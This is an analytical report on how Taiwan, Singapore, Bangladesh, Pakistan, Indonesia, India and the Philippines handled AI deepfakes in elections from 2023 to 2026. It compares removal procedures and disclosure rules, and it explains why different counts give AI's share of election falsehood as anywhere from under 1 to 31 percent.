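The best-known fake before the January 2024 election was a 58-second imitation of Ko Wen-je's voice. It reached newsrooms in mid-August 2023, and Ko's party reported it soon after. The justice ministry's Investigation Bureau announced its finding on 25 August, according to 事實查核中心's *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023). The process took about ten days and did not go through the candidate procedure. According to Chien's *Bureaus to be on disinformation alert*, prosecutors treated the recording as a criminal matter, and it was one of two disinformation cases already open when they announced round-the-clock monitoring for the final week.

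Ten days before that vote, the legislator Lo Chih-cheng said a sex video circulating online was a deepfake, according to Focus Taiwan's *DPP lawmaker claims to have fallen victim to deep fake porn* (2024). Such cases show why lawmakers wanted a police test. A politician's denial proves little, because someone caught in a real video also has reason to call it AI. But a test may not settle the matter either. Police once rated a suspect video only 60 percent likely to be a deepfake, and it is unclear whether a candidate could demand removal with that result.

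The procedure was of little use in Taiwan's 2025 recall votes. Many of the falsehoods that Taiwan FactCheck Center's *An Analysis of False Information Surrounding the Taiwanese “Great Recall” Vote* examined were about ballot boxes, voting dates and polling place locations. Nobody could have asked police to test a false polling date, because it doesn't include anyone's face or voice.

The first official numbers come from the local elections of 28 November 2026. Police received 316 cases of election falsehoods and passed 188 of them, involving 249 people, to prosecutors. They found 21 deepfake recordings, 13 of which involved the election act (林 2026, *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads*). The national police chief, Chang Jung-hsing, complained that the act has specific rules only for deepfake audio and video, and said it may need to cover text and pictures.

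Some coverage made the deepfake problem look larger. 三立新聞網's *候選人根本沒說過！AI深偽影片盯上選舉 警狂抓「219件、176人送辦」* (2026), published on 11 November, reported 219 cases in a story about deepfakes. That number almost certainly covers election falsehoods of all kinds, because a week later the same outlet's *選戰倒數10天！驚見「抹黑、作票傳言」滿天飛 刑事局：已查辦193人* (2026) reported 251 cases for that broader category.

The count of 21 recordings also doesn't measure how often candidates used the removal procedure, because police can find a deepfake without a candidate's request, and a candidate can complain to a platform without going to the police. It doesn't measure how many deepfakes circulated either. The China-linked network alone had posted more than 500 fake videos in the year before the vote.

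One candidate, Chen Su-yueh, did publicly invoke the two-day deadline while running for magistrate of Changhua County in September 2026. Chen's campaign said someone was paying to advertise videos in which AI made Chen say things Chen had never said. The campaign reported the videos to police and demanded that platforms remove them within two days, according to 劉 (2026), in *控AI深偽影片抹黑 陳素月競選團隊報案*.

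The campaign had gone to the police only the day before it announced the demand (林, 2026, *科技應走正道！陳素月團隊遏止 AI 深偽抹黑*). Unless the police finished their test within a day, the platforms had no legal duty to meet the deadline. They may have removed the videos anyway under their own policies, but no outcome has been reported.

### How long each step takes

The two laws differ most in what a candidate has to prove before anything comes down.

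| | Singapore | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Writ to close of polls | Election announcement to the day before the vote |
| Proof | Candidate's declaration | Police test |
| Time limit for officials | None in the bill | None in the act |
| Time limit for platforms | None in the bill | Two days |
| Maximum fine for a platform | S$1 million (about €670,000) | NT$10 million (about €270,000), repeatable |

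Singapore's approach can be much faster, since candidates usually know at once whether they said something. In principle, the Returning Officer could issue a direction within hours of a candidate's request, but nobody has shown publicly that the process works this quickly.

In Taiwan, voting starts at 8 a.m. on a Saturday. If the two days mean 48 hours, a platform has to receive the request by 8 a.m. on Thursday for the deadline to fall before the polls open. The police might need 24 hours for the test, and the candidate might need 12 hours to notice the fake and file the form. In that case, the platform only has to remove the fake before voting starts if it appears by 8 p.m. on Tuesday, three and a half days before the polls open. In Singapore, the same delay would take up almost two fifths of the nine-day campaign.

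The test may take more than a day. In September 2023 the Investigation Bureau said it could get deepfakes off the web within 48 hours, according to FTV News' *Investigation Bureau cracks down on deepfakes ahead of 2024 election* (2023), but the act's two days cover only the platform's step. If a test took as long as the bureau's finding on the Ko recording, a fake would have to appear almost two weeks before the vote to be removed in time.

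In July 2026 opposition legislator Hsu Hsin-ying warned that candidates would report fakes at their local police station, but only the national Criminal Investigation Bureau had the forensic software. Hsu argued that a hundred requests on one day in the last week would cause a backlog, according to 李 (2026), in *揭「AI深偽抹黑」鑑識漏洞 徐欣瑩憂恐動搖年底選舉*. Only 21 deepfakes were found over the whole election, so this probably did not happen. But a backlog is still a risk, because a slow procedure gives candidates a reason not to report fakes.

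Criminal cases take longer, though one in Taiwan in 2026 was quick by the standards of other countries. On 30 October, a Threads user reposted a recording in which a cloned voice of Shen Po-yang, a candidate for mayor of Taipei, said he had taken kickbacks on arms purchases. Prosecutors charged the user on 19 November, nine days before the vote, and asked for a year in prison (詹 2026, *散播沈伯洋收回扣深偽影音！ 桃檢火速起訴求刑1年*). South Korea's election commission took 16 months to file its first complaint under the 90-day ban.

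The speed had a drawback. Prosecutors charged a user who, by their own account, had found the video on a Facebook page and reposted it without checking whether it was true. The report of the indictment does not identify who made the fake.

Under Singapore's faster procedure, the Returning Officer might also order the removal of a genuine recording days before the vote because a candidate called it fake. The candidate could later lose the seat, but people would already have voted without hearing the recording. The prime minister, who leads one of the competing parties, appoints the Returning Officer, so opposition supporters may doubt that officials would treat every candidate's request alike. Taiwan's police test is slower, but it makes it harder for a candidate to get a real recording removed just by claiming it is fake.

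### A fake on the last night

Fakes released on the eve of a vote were a danger before AI. A Taipei Times editorial on the site of the Taiwan Tati Cultural and Educational Foundation attributes the defeat of a mayor of Kaohsiung to a fake audio tape that accused the mayor of having an affair. It warns that a deepfake video released the day before a vote could do more damage.

Suppose such a video of a Taiwanese candidate appears at 8 p.m. on the Friday before a Saturday vote. The candidate can apply for a test only until midnight, because the procedure closes at the end of the day before the vote. Even if police finish within an hour and the request reaches the platform at 10 p.m., the platform legally has until 10 p.m. on Sunday to remove the video, 30 hours after voting ends at 4 p.m. on Saturday.

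Taiwan's prosecutors also planned centres in every district for the 2026 elections that could issue public corrections and notify platforms directly, according to Washinmura's *Taiwan to Set Up Deepfake Response Centers for Year-End Local Elections* (2026). That could save hours, but the election act doesn't require platforms to obey a prosecutor's notice within a fixed time. After deepfakes of politicians circulated on TikTok, the legislator Lin Dai-hua proposed forcing foreign platforms that threaten national security to open offices in Taiwan, according to ThePrint's *Taiwan*.

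Singapore bans publishing, resharing or boosting election advertising on the day before the vote and on polling day, Chelvan and Chan reported. A new fake posted on those days is unlawful whether or not it is realistic, so officials don't need to establish whether the candidate really said the words. This rule is probably more effective than the deepfake law against a fake released the night before the vote, and it would work equally well against one made without AI.

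Neither country has a good way to remove deepfakes from private messages. Singapore exempts such messages from its deepfake ban. In Taiwan, prosecutors opened a case over a deepfake about Liu Chien-kuo, a candidate in Yunlin County, that had spread through local chat groups, according to 三立新聞網's *AI深偽造假「劉建國情史」網路瘋傳！雲檢要查了* (2026). Whoever made it can be punished, but a platform can't easily recall a file that people have already saved and forwarded. On the last night of a campaign, a candidate's own denial, posted within minutes, would probably reach more voters than any removal order.

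After the 2026 elections, Taiwan's interior ministry promised to work on a system for the compulsory removal of election falsehoods in general. The ministry could fix the deepfake procedure first, with little risk to free speech. Lawmakers could keep the police test but set a time limit for it, leave the procedure open until the polls close, and cut the platforms' deadline from two days to three hours in the final week. In the example above, the video would then come down at 1 a.m. on Saturday, seven hours before voting starts.

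## Elections held without an AI disclosure rule

Bangladesh, Pakistan, Indonesia and Sri Lanka had no rule on AI campaign content when they voted in 2024, and neither did Japan in 2025. On polling day in Bangladesh in January 2024, a deepfake on Facebook showed Abdullah Nahid Nigar, a parliamentary candidate in the north of the country, withdrawing from the race. Taiwanese candidates could ask the police to test a suspected fake, but Nigar had no such procedure. If labels and bans work, these countries should have fared worse than neighbours that had them.

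The countries without an AI disclosure rule had general laws against falsehoods, but these did not require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. Bangladesh had its Cyber Security Act of 2023, Pakistan its Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016, and Indonesia its law on electronic information and transactions. Sri Lanka introduced an Online Safety Act in early 2024. Japan's election law sets a penalty of up to four years in prison for publishing false information to defeat a candidate.

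### Pakistan's two kinds of voice clone

Imran Khan, the former prime minister, spent the campaign in jail. His party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), could not hold rallies, so it held one online in December 2023. DW reported that Khan sent out a shorthand script, lawyers expanded it, and the party ran the text through a voice-cloning tool. PTI played the speech at the end of a five-hour stream and labelled it an "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes".

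On 9 February, the day after the vote, Khan's X account posted a victory speech in the same cloned voice. The Tribune (2024) reprinted the Urdu caption, and DailyAI's *Ex-Pakistan Prime Minister Imran Khan declares election victory in AI form* (2024) translates its bracketed words as "produced by artificial intelligence". No law required either label, but PTI had a good reason to add them, since people knew Khan was in jail and would have wondered how he had recorded a speech.

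*Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now* (Sloan, 2024) reported that the cloned voice claimed a two-thirds majority. In the official results, PTI-backed candidates were the largest group in parliament but fell well short of a majority, which PTI blamed on rigging. The label correctly disclosed that the voice was AI-generated, but it didn't help listeners judge whether the claim was true.

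Someone also used Khan's voice to deceive. BOOM debunked a claim that PTI was pulling out of the election and tagged the item as an AI voice clone. On 7 February, the day before the vote, Khan's account posted a message he had recorded before his arrest.

By then Khan's account had been releasing AI voice messages throughout the run-up, so supporters could not reject a clip merely because it sounded artificial. An "AI-generated" label would have been accurate on both the authorised speech and the forgery. They differed in whether Khan had approved the words, and the best evidence of that was the account that posted them. The Philippine disclaimer comes closer to addressing this problem because it has to confirm consent, though a forger can falsely claim consent too.

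### Indonesia's cartoon and its dead president

Prabowo Subianto's campaign also used AI openly. Prabowo, a former general whom rights groups accuse of abuses in the 1990s, appeared on billboards and TikTok as a chubby-cheeked cartoon that the campaign made with an image generator. The cartoon was clearly not a photograph. It softened his harsh image, and a label would probably not have weakened that effect.

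In January 2024 Erwin Aksa, a deputy chairman of the Golkar party, posted a video in which Suharto, Indonesia's former dictator, asked people to vote for Golkar's candidates. It drew millions of views on X. Suharto had died in 2008, so few viewers can have thought the footage was real. The video appealed to nostalgia and attributed a new endorsement to someone who could not consent to it.

In the deceptive case from that month, an audio clip seemed to capture Surya Paloh, a party leader who backed Prabowo's rival Anies Baswedan, scolding Anies. Anies' team called it an AI fake. Indonesia's paid commentators, known as "buzzers", had been attacking candidates for years without AI.

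### Bangladesh in January 2024

Aman, writing for the Bangladeshi research group Dismislab, found that AI disinformation was not widespread in the country but that two videos had drawn attention. These videos, the best-documented deepfakes in Bangladesh, falsely showed two independent women candidates, Nigar in Gaibandha-1 and Beauty Begum in Bogura-2, withdrawing from their races.

Raso's *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook* established that AI had produced the Nigar video. The Daily Star's *Deepfake video targeting Gaibandha-1 candidate surfaces on Facebook* reported that the video's caption claimed she had withdrawn on the prime minister's orders. The mention of the prime minister made the lie more believable because the ruling party dominated the election. BOOM had also fact-checked a deepfake of a Dhaka police chief urging people to boycott the vote.

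Nobody has publicly identified who made the two withdrawal videos. Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) cites a Financial Times report that pro-government news outlets and influencers promoted AI disinformation made with cheap tools. It also notes that online disinformation was less common than experts had predicted, possibly because the main opposition parties boycotted the election. The ruling party won 223 of the 300 seats, according to International IDEA, so there was little reason to spend money on fakes.

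### Sri Lanka and Japan

Sri Lanka and Japan add little to the comparison because no synthetic clip from Sri Lanka's presidential race or Japan's upper house election became as widely cited an example as Khan's speech. Japan's best-known political fake dates from November 2023, when a clip spread on X in which Prime Minister Fumio Kishida seemed to make obscene remarks under a television channel's logo. The man who made it said it was a joke. Much of the worry about Japan's July 2025 election concerned foreign-run accounts.

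Japan's parliament revised the election law in spring 2025, but the changes concerned candidates' posters. Lawmakers postponed discussion of false information on social media.

### The same clips under other countries' rules

One way to judge what these countries lacked is to apply their neighbours' rules to the best-known clips.

| Clip | Philippines | India, October 2025 advisory | South Korea, last 90 days | Singapore, campaign period |
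|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's December speech, labelled and approved by Khan | Lawful with the full disclaimer | Lawful with a label | Banned | Not covered, since Khan was barred from standing |
| Prabowo cartoon | Label required | Label required | Lawful, since not realistic | Lawful, since not realistic |
| Suharto video | In breach, since nobody could give consent | Probably lawful with a label | Probably banned | Not covered, since Suharto was not a candidate |
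| Fake withdrawal of a candidate | Banned | Removal within three hours, if on a party account | Banned | Banned |

A labelling duty would have changed little. PTI labelled its speeches anyway, few viewers needed to be told that the cartoon or Suharto was artificial, and whoever faked the withdrawals would have ignored the duty. A ban like South Korea's would have done the most harm here, because it would have silenced a jailed politician who had told listeners how his speeches were made. The fake withdrawals were the most dangerous clips, and the useful powers against them were fast removal and punishment.

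### Indonesia's ruling on candidate photos

Indonesia's response to AI came from its Constitutional Court and concerned candidates' portraits. Gugum Ridho Putra, an advocate petitioning as a voter, asked the court to rewrite the 2017 election law so that candidates could campaign only with recent photos made "without digital manipulation or artificial intelligence (AI) technology". That wording is from his revised petition, as reported in the court's *Advocate Revise Petition on Election Contestants’ Personal Images* (2024), published three weeks before the February vote.

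Indonesia's Constitutional Court granted part of the request on 2 January 2025, after both the national vote and the November 2024 regional elections. The law defines campaigning as persuading voters with a candidate's vision, mission, programme or "self-image", according to VOI's *The Constitutional Court Affirms That Election Campaign Photos Should Not Be Overdesigned*. The court ruled that "self-image" must mean original, recent photos that have not been "excessively edited/manipulated" with AI. The word "excessively" is a compromise, because the petitioner had wanted no manipulation at all.

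The judges of Indonesia's Constitutional Court reasoned that voters have a constitutional right to correct information (Constitutional Court of Indonesia, *AI-Enhanced 'Personal Image' Pictures Violate Principles of 'Confidential' and 'Honest'*, 2025). Reuters quoted them as saying that manipulated images "can compromise the voter's ability to make an informed decision" (The Star, *Expert*, 2025).

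The ruling is a poor fit for the problems of 2024. It limits how candidates can enhance their own images, so it would not apply to the fake recording of Surya Paloh or to any other forgery by an opponent. Read literally, it might apply to Prabowo's cartoon, which is not an original photo, although the cartoon deceived nobody. Labelling an image does not exempt it, and retouching by hand seems to be allowed, however extensive. The court also changed a definition without creating an offence, so the penalty is uncertain.

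Indonesia may follow with a broader law. The Asia Pacific Centre for the Responsibility to Protect reported that a bill against disinformation and propaganda was worrying civil society groups there in early 2026.

### What Bangladesh wrote into law for 2026

A mass uprising toppled Bangladesh's Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in 2024, and an interim government organised a new election for 12 February 2026. According to Arizona State University's profile of Comelec, the Philippine election commission, the election authorities of Bangladesh and the Maldives used the "Philippine model" for their AI rules. Comelec's experts might overstate their influence, but the Bangladeshi and Philippine rules are similar in some ways. Bangladeshi candidates had to register their social media accounts before campaigning online, and a new law banned bots and fake accounts that spread disinformation. Bangladesh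 did not adopt the AI disclaimer requirement, the best-known part of the Philippine resolution.

The new Article 73A of the Representation of the People Order, the main election law, bans false or misleading content meant to harm candidates or influence the result, whether or not AI made it. A breach is a "corrupt practice". In November 2025 the Election Commission added a code of conduct, with penalties of up to six months in prison and a fine of 150,000 taka (about €1,050), according to BSS's *EC issues electoral code of conduct banning posters, drones in campaign* (2025). The code forbids using AI "with dishonest intent" and bars parties, candidates and people acting for them from sharing false or misleading content to deceive voters or damage someone's reputation.

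Whether an AI video was illegal therefore depended on intent. Abrar and Islam report in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules* that a commission official told them dishonest intent mainly means spreading false information. An invented Hindu farmer who praises an Islamist party could count as false information, or only as an advertisement with an artificial actor. Abrar and Islam wrote that AI campaigning was not prohibited as such, but the EU Election Observation Mission to Bangladesh, looking at similar videos, wrote that campaigners used AI to mimic popular support "although prohibited by law".

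The Supreme Court lawyer Jyotirmoy Barua told Abrar and Islam that the law was unclear and that the commission should have required disclaimers. His point is probably the best argument for a disclosure rule in any of these countries, because an official can see in seconds that a video of an invented voter has no label, but proving that its maker meant to mislead could take months. Barua said in January that the commission still had time to require labels, but the EU mission's description of the rules, published after the vote, does not mention such a requirement.

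### The first campaign under the Bangladeshi rule

Between 1 and 15 January 2026, Abrar and Islam collected AI videos from 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted them, and from the linked YouTube and TikTok accounts.

| Platform | AI videos | Without an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 576 | 60% |
| YouTube | 181 | 94% |
| TikTok | 50 | 100% |

Overall, about 240 of the 807 uploads (30 percent) had a label. The share of viewers who could see a label was lower, because Facebook showed its label only in the main app and not in the Lite version or on a computer. No Bangladeshi law required labels, so the table shows what the platforms' own policies achieved.

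Many of the videos showed invented voters. In one, a man presented as a Hindu said that "we Hindus" would vote for Jamaat-e-Islami, an Islamist party, and over 1.6 million people watched it, according to The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI*. Another showed a woman with one arm who said a party had cheated her out of a disability card. Prothom Alo's *AI-generated videos spread disinformation online, authorities yet to act* found that she closely resembled a garment worker who lost an arm in the 2013 Rana Plaza factory collapse. The video got almost a million views in eight days. Commenters thanked and blessed such characters as if they were real.

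One administrator told Abrar and Islam that he made the videos because he wanted an Islamic party in power, and that his pages also earned money. If he was telling the truth, he was a supporter acting without a party's backing. The code covers people acting on a candidate's behalf, so it may not have applied to him.

Both main camps used AI, though not equally. The EU mission found 173 AI videos with 23 million views. More than half of the videos promoted Jamaat, and a fifth promoted the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP). Most of the fakes that fact-checkers caught targeted the BNP. In Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026), 47 of 72 cases targeted the BNP and 13 targeted Jamaat. A Jamaat official nevertheless told Prothom Alo that his party was "being targeted the most".

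Enforcement was slow. By mid-January, a month after the chief election commissioner had promised legal action against AI falsehoods on television, Prothom Alo found no report of action against anyone. On 14 January the army warned the public about AI videos that misused its image. Four days later, a clip of an invented soldier endorsing a party was still online, with over a million views. On 4 February, two weeks into the campaign and eight days before the vote, the commission wrote to ask local returning officers to enforce the social media rules and collect data on which platforms candidates were using, according to BSS's *EC directs strict adherence to social media conduct rules for Nat’l Polls* (2026).

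The law made local electoral committees responsible for enforcing Article 73A, but the EU mission judged that they lacked the technical means to do it. The committees ruled on more than 510 campaign violations and disputes, fined at least 55 people and referred 15 cases to the police, but no public record links any of these penalties to AI.

Bangladesh also struggled to get harmful posts removed. A 21-member government team reported them around the clock, but platforms promptly removed only 29 percent in the month to late January, according to DigiBanglaTech's *NCA Flags Election Misinformation as Platforms Take Down 29% of Reported Content* (2026). Meta had approved 94 percent of Comelec's requests within a day. The two figures cover different platforms and kinds of requests, and Bangladesh published no record of its requests, but the gap is still large. In Bangladesh, only TikTok had a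 formal agreement with the commission.

### The fake withdrawal returns

In January, the election expert Abdul Alim asked Prothom Alo what would happen if an AI video claimed that a candidate had withdrawn. Raso, in *2026 election misinformation trends*, documented such videos around polling day. In them, two independent candidates, Ataur Rahman Khan Angur and Samiran Dewan, seemed to withdraw and ask people to vote for a rival. Article 73A clearly covered these videos, which were almost exact copies of the 2024 fakes.

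The main defence was the candidates' own denials, which required no AI law. Angur rejected the claims in Facebook videos, and other candidates who faced similar rumours denied them live or on their verified pages, according to Rahman.

Most last-minute falsehoods did not involve AI. Fact-checkers recorded 95 false election claims in the 48 hours of compulsory campaign silence before the vote. They found only 11 AI-made items in the same period, even counting political falsehoods unrelated to the election. Writing that a candidate has withdrawn, or putting a new caption on old footage, is quicker than generating a video.

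IANS's *AI‑generated deception widely used to shape Bangladesh election outcomes* reported that the non-profit Activate Rights had found explicit images of women candidates made with generative AI. Labelling these images as AI-generated would not have made them less humiliating. According to the EU mission, most women candidates who suffered sexual abuse online spoke about it only to the media, and only one activist filed a complaint, partly because few people trusted the police to investigate.

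The commission has since drafted stricter rules for local elections. The June 2026 draft forbids candidates and their supporters to use AI or edited content dishonestly and would let the commission cancel a candidacy for breaking the rules, according to Dhaka Times' *নির্বাচনি প্রচারে এআই ব্যবহারে কড়াকড়ি* (2026). The earlier code may not have covered the page administrator, and adding supporters closes that gap. Shahzeb Mahmood of the Tech Global Institute, a research organisation, had criticised a more basic weakness in the 2025 code. He argued in The Business Standard's *Bangladesh’s election code of conduct falls short of addressing digital risks* that the commission had created new speech offences while avoiding the question of who would enforce them, which a harsher penalty does not resolve.

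### Did countries without rules fare worse?

There is no sign that AI disclosure rules worked, but the evidence could not show it if they had, because each country's figures measure something different. South Korea counts deletion requests, Taiwan counts recordings that police confirm as deepfakes, and Bangladesh's figures come from fact-checkers. Nine Bangladeshi organisations debunked 150 AI-made political items around the 2026 vote, while police in Taiwan found 21 deepfakes later that year. But Bangladesh has more than seven times as many people as Taiwan, and its fact-checkers included clumsy images that Taiwanese police would never have tested.

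Press freedom also matters, because many Bangladeshi journalists were censoring themselves in January 2024, and some fakes that helped the government may never have reached a fact-checker. The timing of each election matters even more. Pakistan and Indonesia voted in early 2024, when convincing fake audio was easy to make but convincing fake video was not. By January 2026, hobbyists in Bangladesh were making hundreds of videos of invented voters, and often the only giveaway was a cut every eight seconds.

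Bangladesh's own record is no better as a test, because its two elections differed in more than the ban. AI fakes rose from a handful in 2024 to 150 after the ban. But the opposition boycotted the first election, leaving little contest, while the second was a real contest with better AI tools and more people checking for fakes. The record does show that a ban without the means to enforce it did not prevent the most damaging kind of fake.

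The Indian state of West Bengal offers a fairer comparison with Bangladesh. It voted within a few months of Bangladesh, and voters there share a language and use much the same platforms, but its parties had a duty to label AI content. In neighbouring Assam, the compliance rate that spring could have been anywhere up to 60 percent, against 40 percent on the Bangladeshi Facebook pages with no duty, so the existing audits cannot show which rate was higher. Researchers could settle the question by sampling official party pages in West Bengal and Bangladesh for the same months and counting the labels. If the West Bengal parties labelled far more often, that would mean even an advisory without penalties changed what campaigns do.

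## How much election falsehood was synthetic and what influence was measured

Countries with and without AI rules are hard to compare partly because researchers and fact-checkers count synthetic falsehoods differently. In their counts, mainly from India in 2024 and the Philippines in 2025, the synthetic share ranges from under 1 percent to 31 percent, mostly because they divided by different totals. There is much less evidence on whether any of this material influenced voters.

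### Viral messages in rural India

Most studies of online falsehood use public posts, but Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse* examines private messages. About 400 people in three Indian villages donated over a million items from more than 1,000 WhatsApp groups. Garimella's team examined by hand the roughly 2,000 items that WhatsApp had tagged "forwarded many times".

Fewer than a dozen were recognisably AI-made, or at most 0.6 percent. Some were deceptive, such as images of a futuristic railway station that people passed off as the new one in Ayodhya. One video showed a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims. Others were erotic or inspirational clips unrelated to politics.

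In June 2024, Garimella and Simon Chauchard published a count in *Nature* of AI content in viral messages from Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) gives the figures as 1,858 viral messages from 500 users, of which 1 percent, or about 19, contained AI content. The draft and published figures don't match exactly, but both are tiny.

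The messages in the draft date from August to October 2023, and the published count probably draws on the same collection. Voting began on 19 April 2024, so the 1 percent describes everyday messaging in villages about six months before the election. During the vote, Garimella again put the AI share at "maybe 1%", according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*, but it is unclear whether that estimate used newer messages. The donors were also volunteers, and Garimella warns that they don't represent India as a whole.

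### What fact-checkers counted

The largest count from the campaign comes from Project Shakti, a Google-funded alliance of Indian fact-checkers and newsrooms. Its coordinator, Syed Nazakat, told Nyariki in an interview for the journalism institute Poynter that the alliance produced over 6,600 fact-checks in three months. About 2 percent, or some 130, concerned AI-generated content. Shakti's newsrooms translated and republished each other's work, so a single fake could be counted more than once.

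*2024 Elections Report* (Jacob, 2024) analysed the 258 election fact-checks that the Indian site BOOM published between March and May 2024. Twelve of them (4.7 percent) involved AI, including nine voice clones, while 111 involved old or unrelated footage presented as recent. Logically Facts (2024), another fact-checking organisation, debunked 224 false claims between 1 February and 4 June and found that edited videos, old footage and cheapfakes were the most common tools.

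Meta's figure covers more countries. Clegg (2024), then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation. The figure covers election periods in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Clegg gives no separate figure for any Asian country.

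In the Philippines, by contrast, partners in the Tsek.ph coalition debunked 35 separate claims involving altered material between 11 February and 10 May 2025, of which 11 (31 percent) were probably deepfakes and 24 were shallowfakes (Gonzales and Chua, 2025, *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*).

| Source | Period | What the total includes | Total | AI-made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
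| Garimella | August to October 2023 | Viral WhatsApp items, true or false | Over 2,000 | Fewer than 12 | Under 0.6% |
| Gupta and Mathews, on the published version | Probably the same | Viral WhatsApp messages, true or false | 1,858 | About 19 | 1% |
| Nyariki, on Project Shakti | Three months around the 2024 vote | Fact-checks | Over 6,600 | About 130 | 2% |
| Jacob | March to May 2024 | Election fact-checks | 258 | 12 | 4.7% |
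| Clegg | Major elections of 2024 | All fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Not given | Not given | Under 1% |
| Gonzales and Chua | February to May 2025 | Altered claims only | 35 | 11 | 31% |

### Why 1, 2 and 31 percent do not conflict

An invented example shows how all three percentages can describe the same situation. Suppose 1,000 messages go viral. AI made ten of them, of which six are devotional pictures or jokes and four are deceptive. Another 196 are false but were made without AI. Of these, 187 are plain false claims or real pictures with false captions, and the other nine were altered by hand.

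A researcher who counts all viral messages finds that AI made 10 of 1,000, or 1 percent. A fact-checker who counts only falsehoods finds 4 of 200, or 2 percent. A second fact-checker, who counts only altered material, finds 4 of 13, or 31 percent.

The BOOM data allow a rough test of this. Jacob counted 12 AI items and 53 fact-checks of cropped, morphed or otherwise manipulated content. AI's share of altered items was 18 percent (12 of 65) if the two groups were separate, or 23 percent (12 of 53) if the 53 included the AI items. Restricting BOOM's total to altered material, as in the Philippines, therefore raises the AI share from under 5 percent to around 20 percent.

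The remaining gap between India and the Philippines may reflect a year of better tools, or it may be chance. The Philippine figure is based on only 35 claims, and three fewer deepfakes would have lowered it to 23 percent. Some of the 11 deepfakes were scams that used the faces of newsreaders and business leaders to sell products, so the figure overstates how much election falsehood was synthetic.

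Meta's share is low partly because the company counted only political or social AI content, but compared it with a total that included fact-checked misinformation on any subject. Meta also doesn't fact-check politicians, as *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024) notes, so a deceptive AI video on a candidate's own page might never be counted.

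*India*, a summary by the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), reports 62 unique AI-related cases in 1,536 news articles from January to June 2024. The 4 percent ratio of cases to articles is not a meaningful share, because several articles can cover the same case and the cases can include harmless uses of AI, such as translating Modi's speeches. Journalists noticed at least 62 uses of AI, far more than BOOM's 12 debunked items.

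### Synthetic material that the counts miss

Fact-checkers can only count the fakes they recognise, and voice clones are especially hard to spot. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit, set up by an alliance of Indian fact-checkers, let the public send in suspicious recordings over WhatsApp. If at least three detection tools indicated AI, its staff passed the file to forensic experts. According to ThePrint's *There were fewer deepfakes during the Lok Sabha elections*, the unit saw more videos with synthetic audio than deepfakes, and the tools struggled with AI speech mixed with music or background noise. Nine of BOOM's 12 AI items were voice clones, so the most common kind of fake was probably also the easiest to miss.

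The main result for 2024, that most falsehoods were made without AI, would hold even if fact-checkers missed many AI fakes. AI fakes made up 2 percent of the falsehoods in Shakti's count. If Indian fact-checkers caught only one AI fake in five but caught every other falsehood, there would have been ten AI fakes for every 98 other falsehoods, and the AI share would rise to about 9 percent.

A larger gap in the counts is material that is synthetic but not clearly false. Dhanuraj and colleagues describe how Shakti Singh Rathore, a member of the ruling BJP in Rajasthan, spent $24,000 on personalised AI videos and phone calls to reach 1.2 million people, or two cents a person. The messages had no AI disclaimer, and according to the paper, people who receive such calls often don't realise the voice is artificial.

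None of the studies would have picked up these messages. Fact-checkers have no reason to debunk a friendly greeting, and WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" tag wouldn't help because a video that addresses one voter by name is not worth forwarding. Garimella's argument that the sample should capture anything that spread widely is reasonable for a viral clip, but a campaign can reach a million people with a million slightly different videos, none of which goes viral.

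AI-written text is probably the hardest synthetic content to count. Garimella found none, but concedes that this may be because people can't tell it from human writing. In *Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 study of how creators of political content use AI and how others try to counter it, interviewees describe "AIPasta", in which AI rewords one message many times so that the copies look like the views of different people. These messages contain no face or voice that could alert a fact-checker.

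### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Most of the low figures come from a time when good fakes in Indian languages were expensive. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *Deepfakes during elections* (2024), written with the company that coordinated Shakti, explains that the tools handled regional languages, accents and cultural references badly. It calls India's diversity a "natural barrier" to deepfakes and predicts that the barrier will weaken as costs fall. Mayank Vatsa, whose university department built a detection tool, had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes over three months of the campaign, but Jacob reported that the department processed only 800 to 1,000.

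By the summer of 2025, a firm in Bihar was already sending voters videos of Modi speaking their local dialects, so the 1 or 2 percent from India's last general election is a poor guide to the next one.

Newer figures are scarce, and none is comparable to Shakti's. Taiwanese police figures for the November 2026 local elections imply that deepfakes made up 4 to 7 percent of election falsehood cases, depending on whether the count includes recordings outside the election law. In Bangladesh, fact-checkers found about one AI-made political item for every nine false election claims in the last 48 hours before the February 2026 vote, though some of the AI items were unrelated to the election. South Korea's deletion requests cover only the deepfakes that officials acted on, so they don't show what share of all falsehoods were deepfakes.

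These numbers are consistent with a rise in the AI share of election falsehoods since 2024, perhaps to between 5 and 12 percent. But they come from different groups in different countries, and the police and fact-checkers chose which cases to examine.

The measured share of synthetic content depends heavily on what is counted. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research that found about 12 percent of the images in ordinary users' X posts on the 2024 US presidential race were AI-generated. That is a share of all images in those posts, most of which make no claim that anyone could fact-check. A similar study of Asian posts would show how common synthetic campaign material is there, whether or not it deceives people.

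### The EU mission's judgement on the Philippines

The EU Election Observation Mission concluded that disinformation had a limited impact on the online campaign for the Philippine midterm election in May 2025. This is the clearest official finding on influence from any of the elections with a disclosure rule. It covers all disinformation, and the mission gave no separate assessment of AI.

The mission reported that the main fact-checking organisations, Vera Files and Rappler, reviewed only 57 election-related posts during the campaign, 46 on national matters and 11 on local ones. The mission's own monitors assessed the tone and content of 99,642 posts published between 28 March and 11 May, and judged 51,829 of them, or 52 percent, to be about the election.

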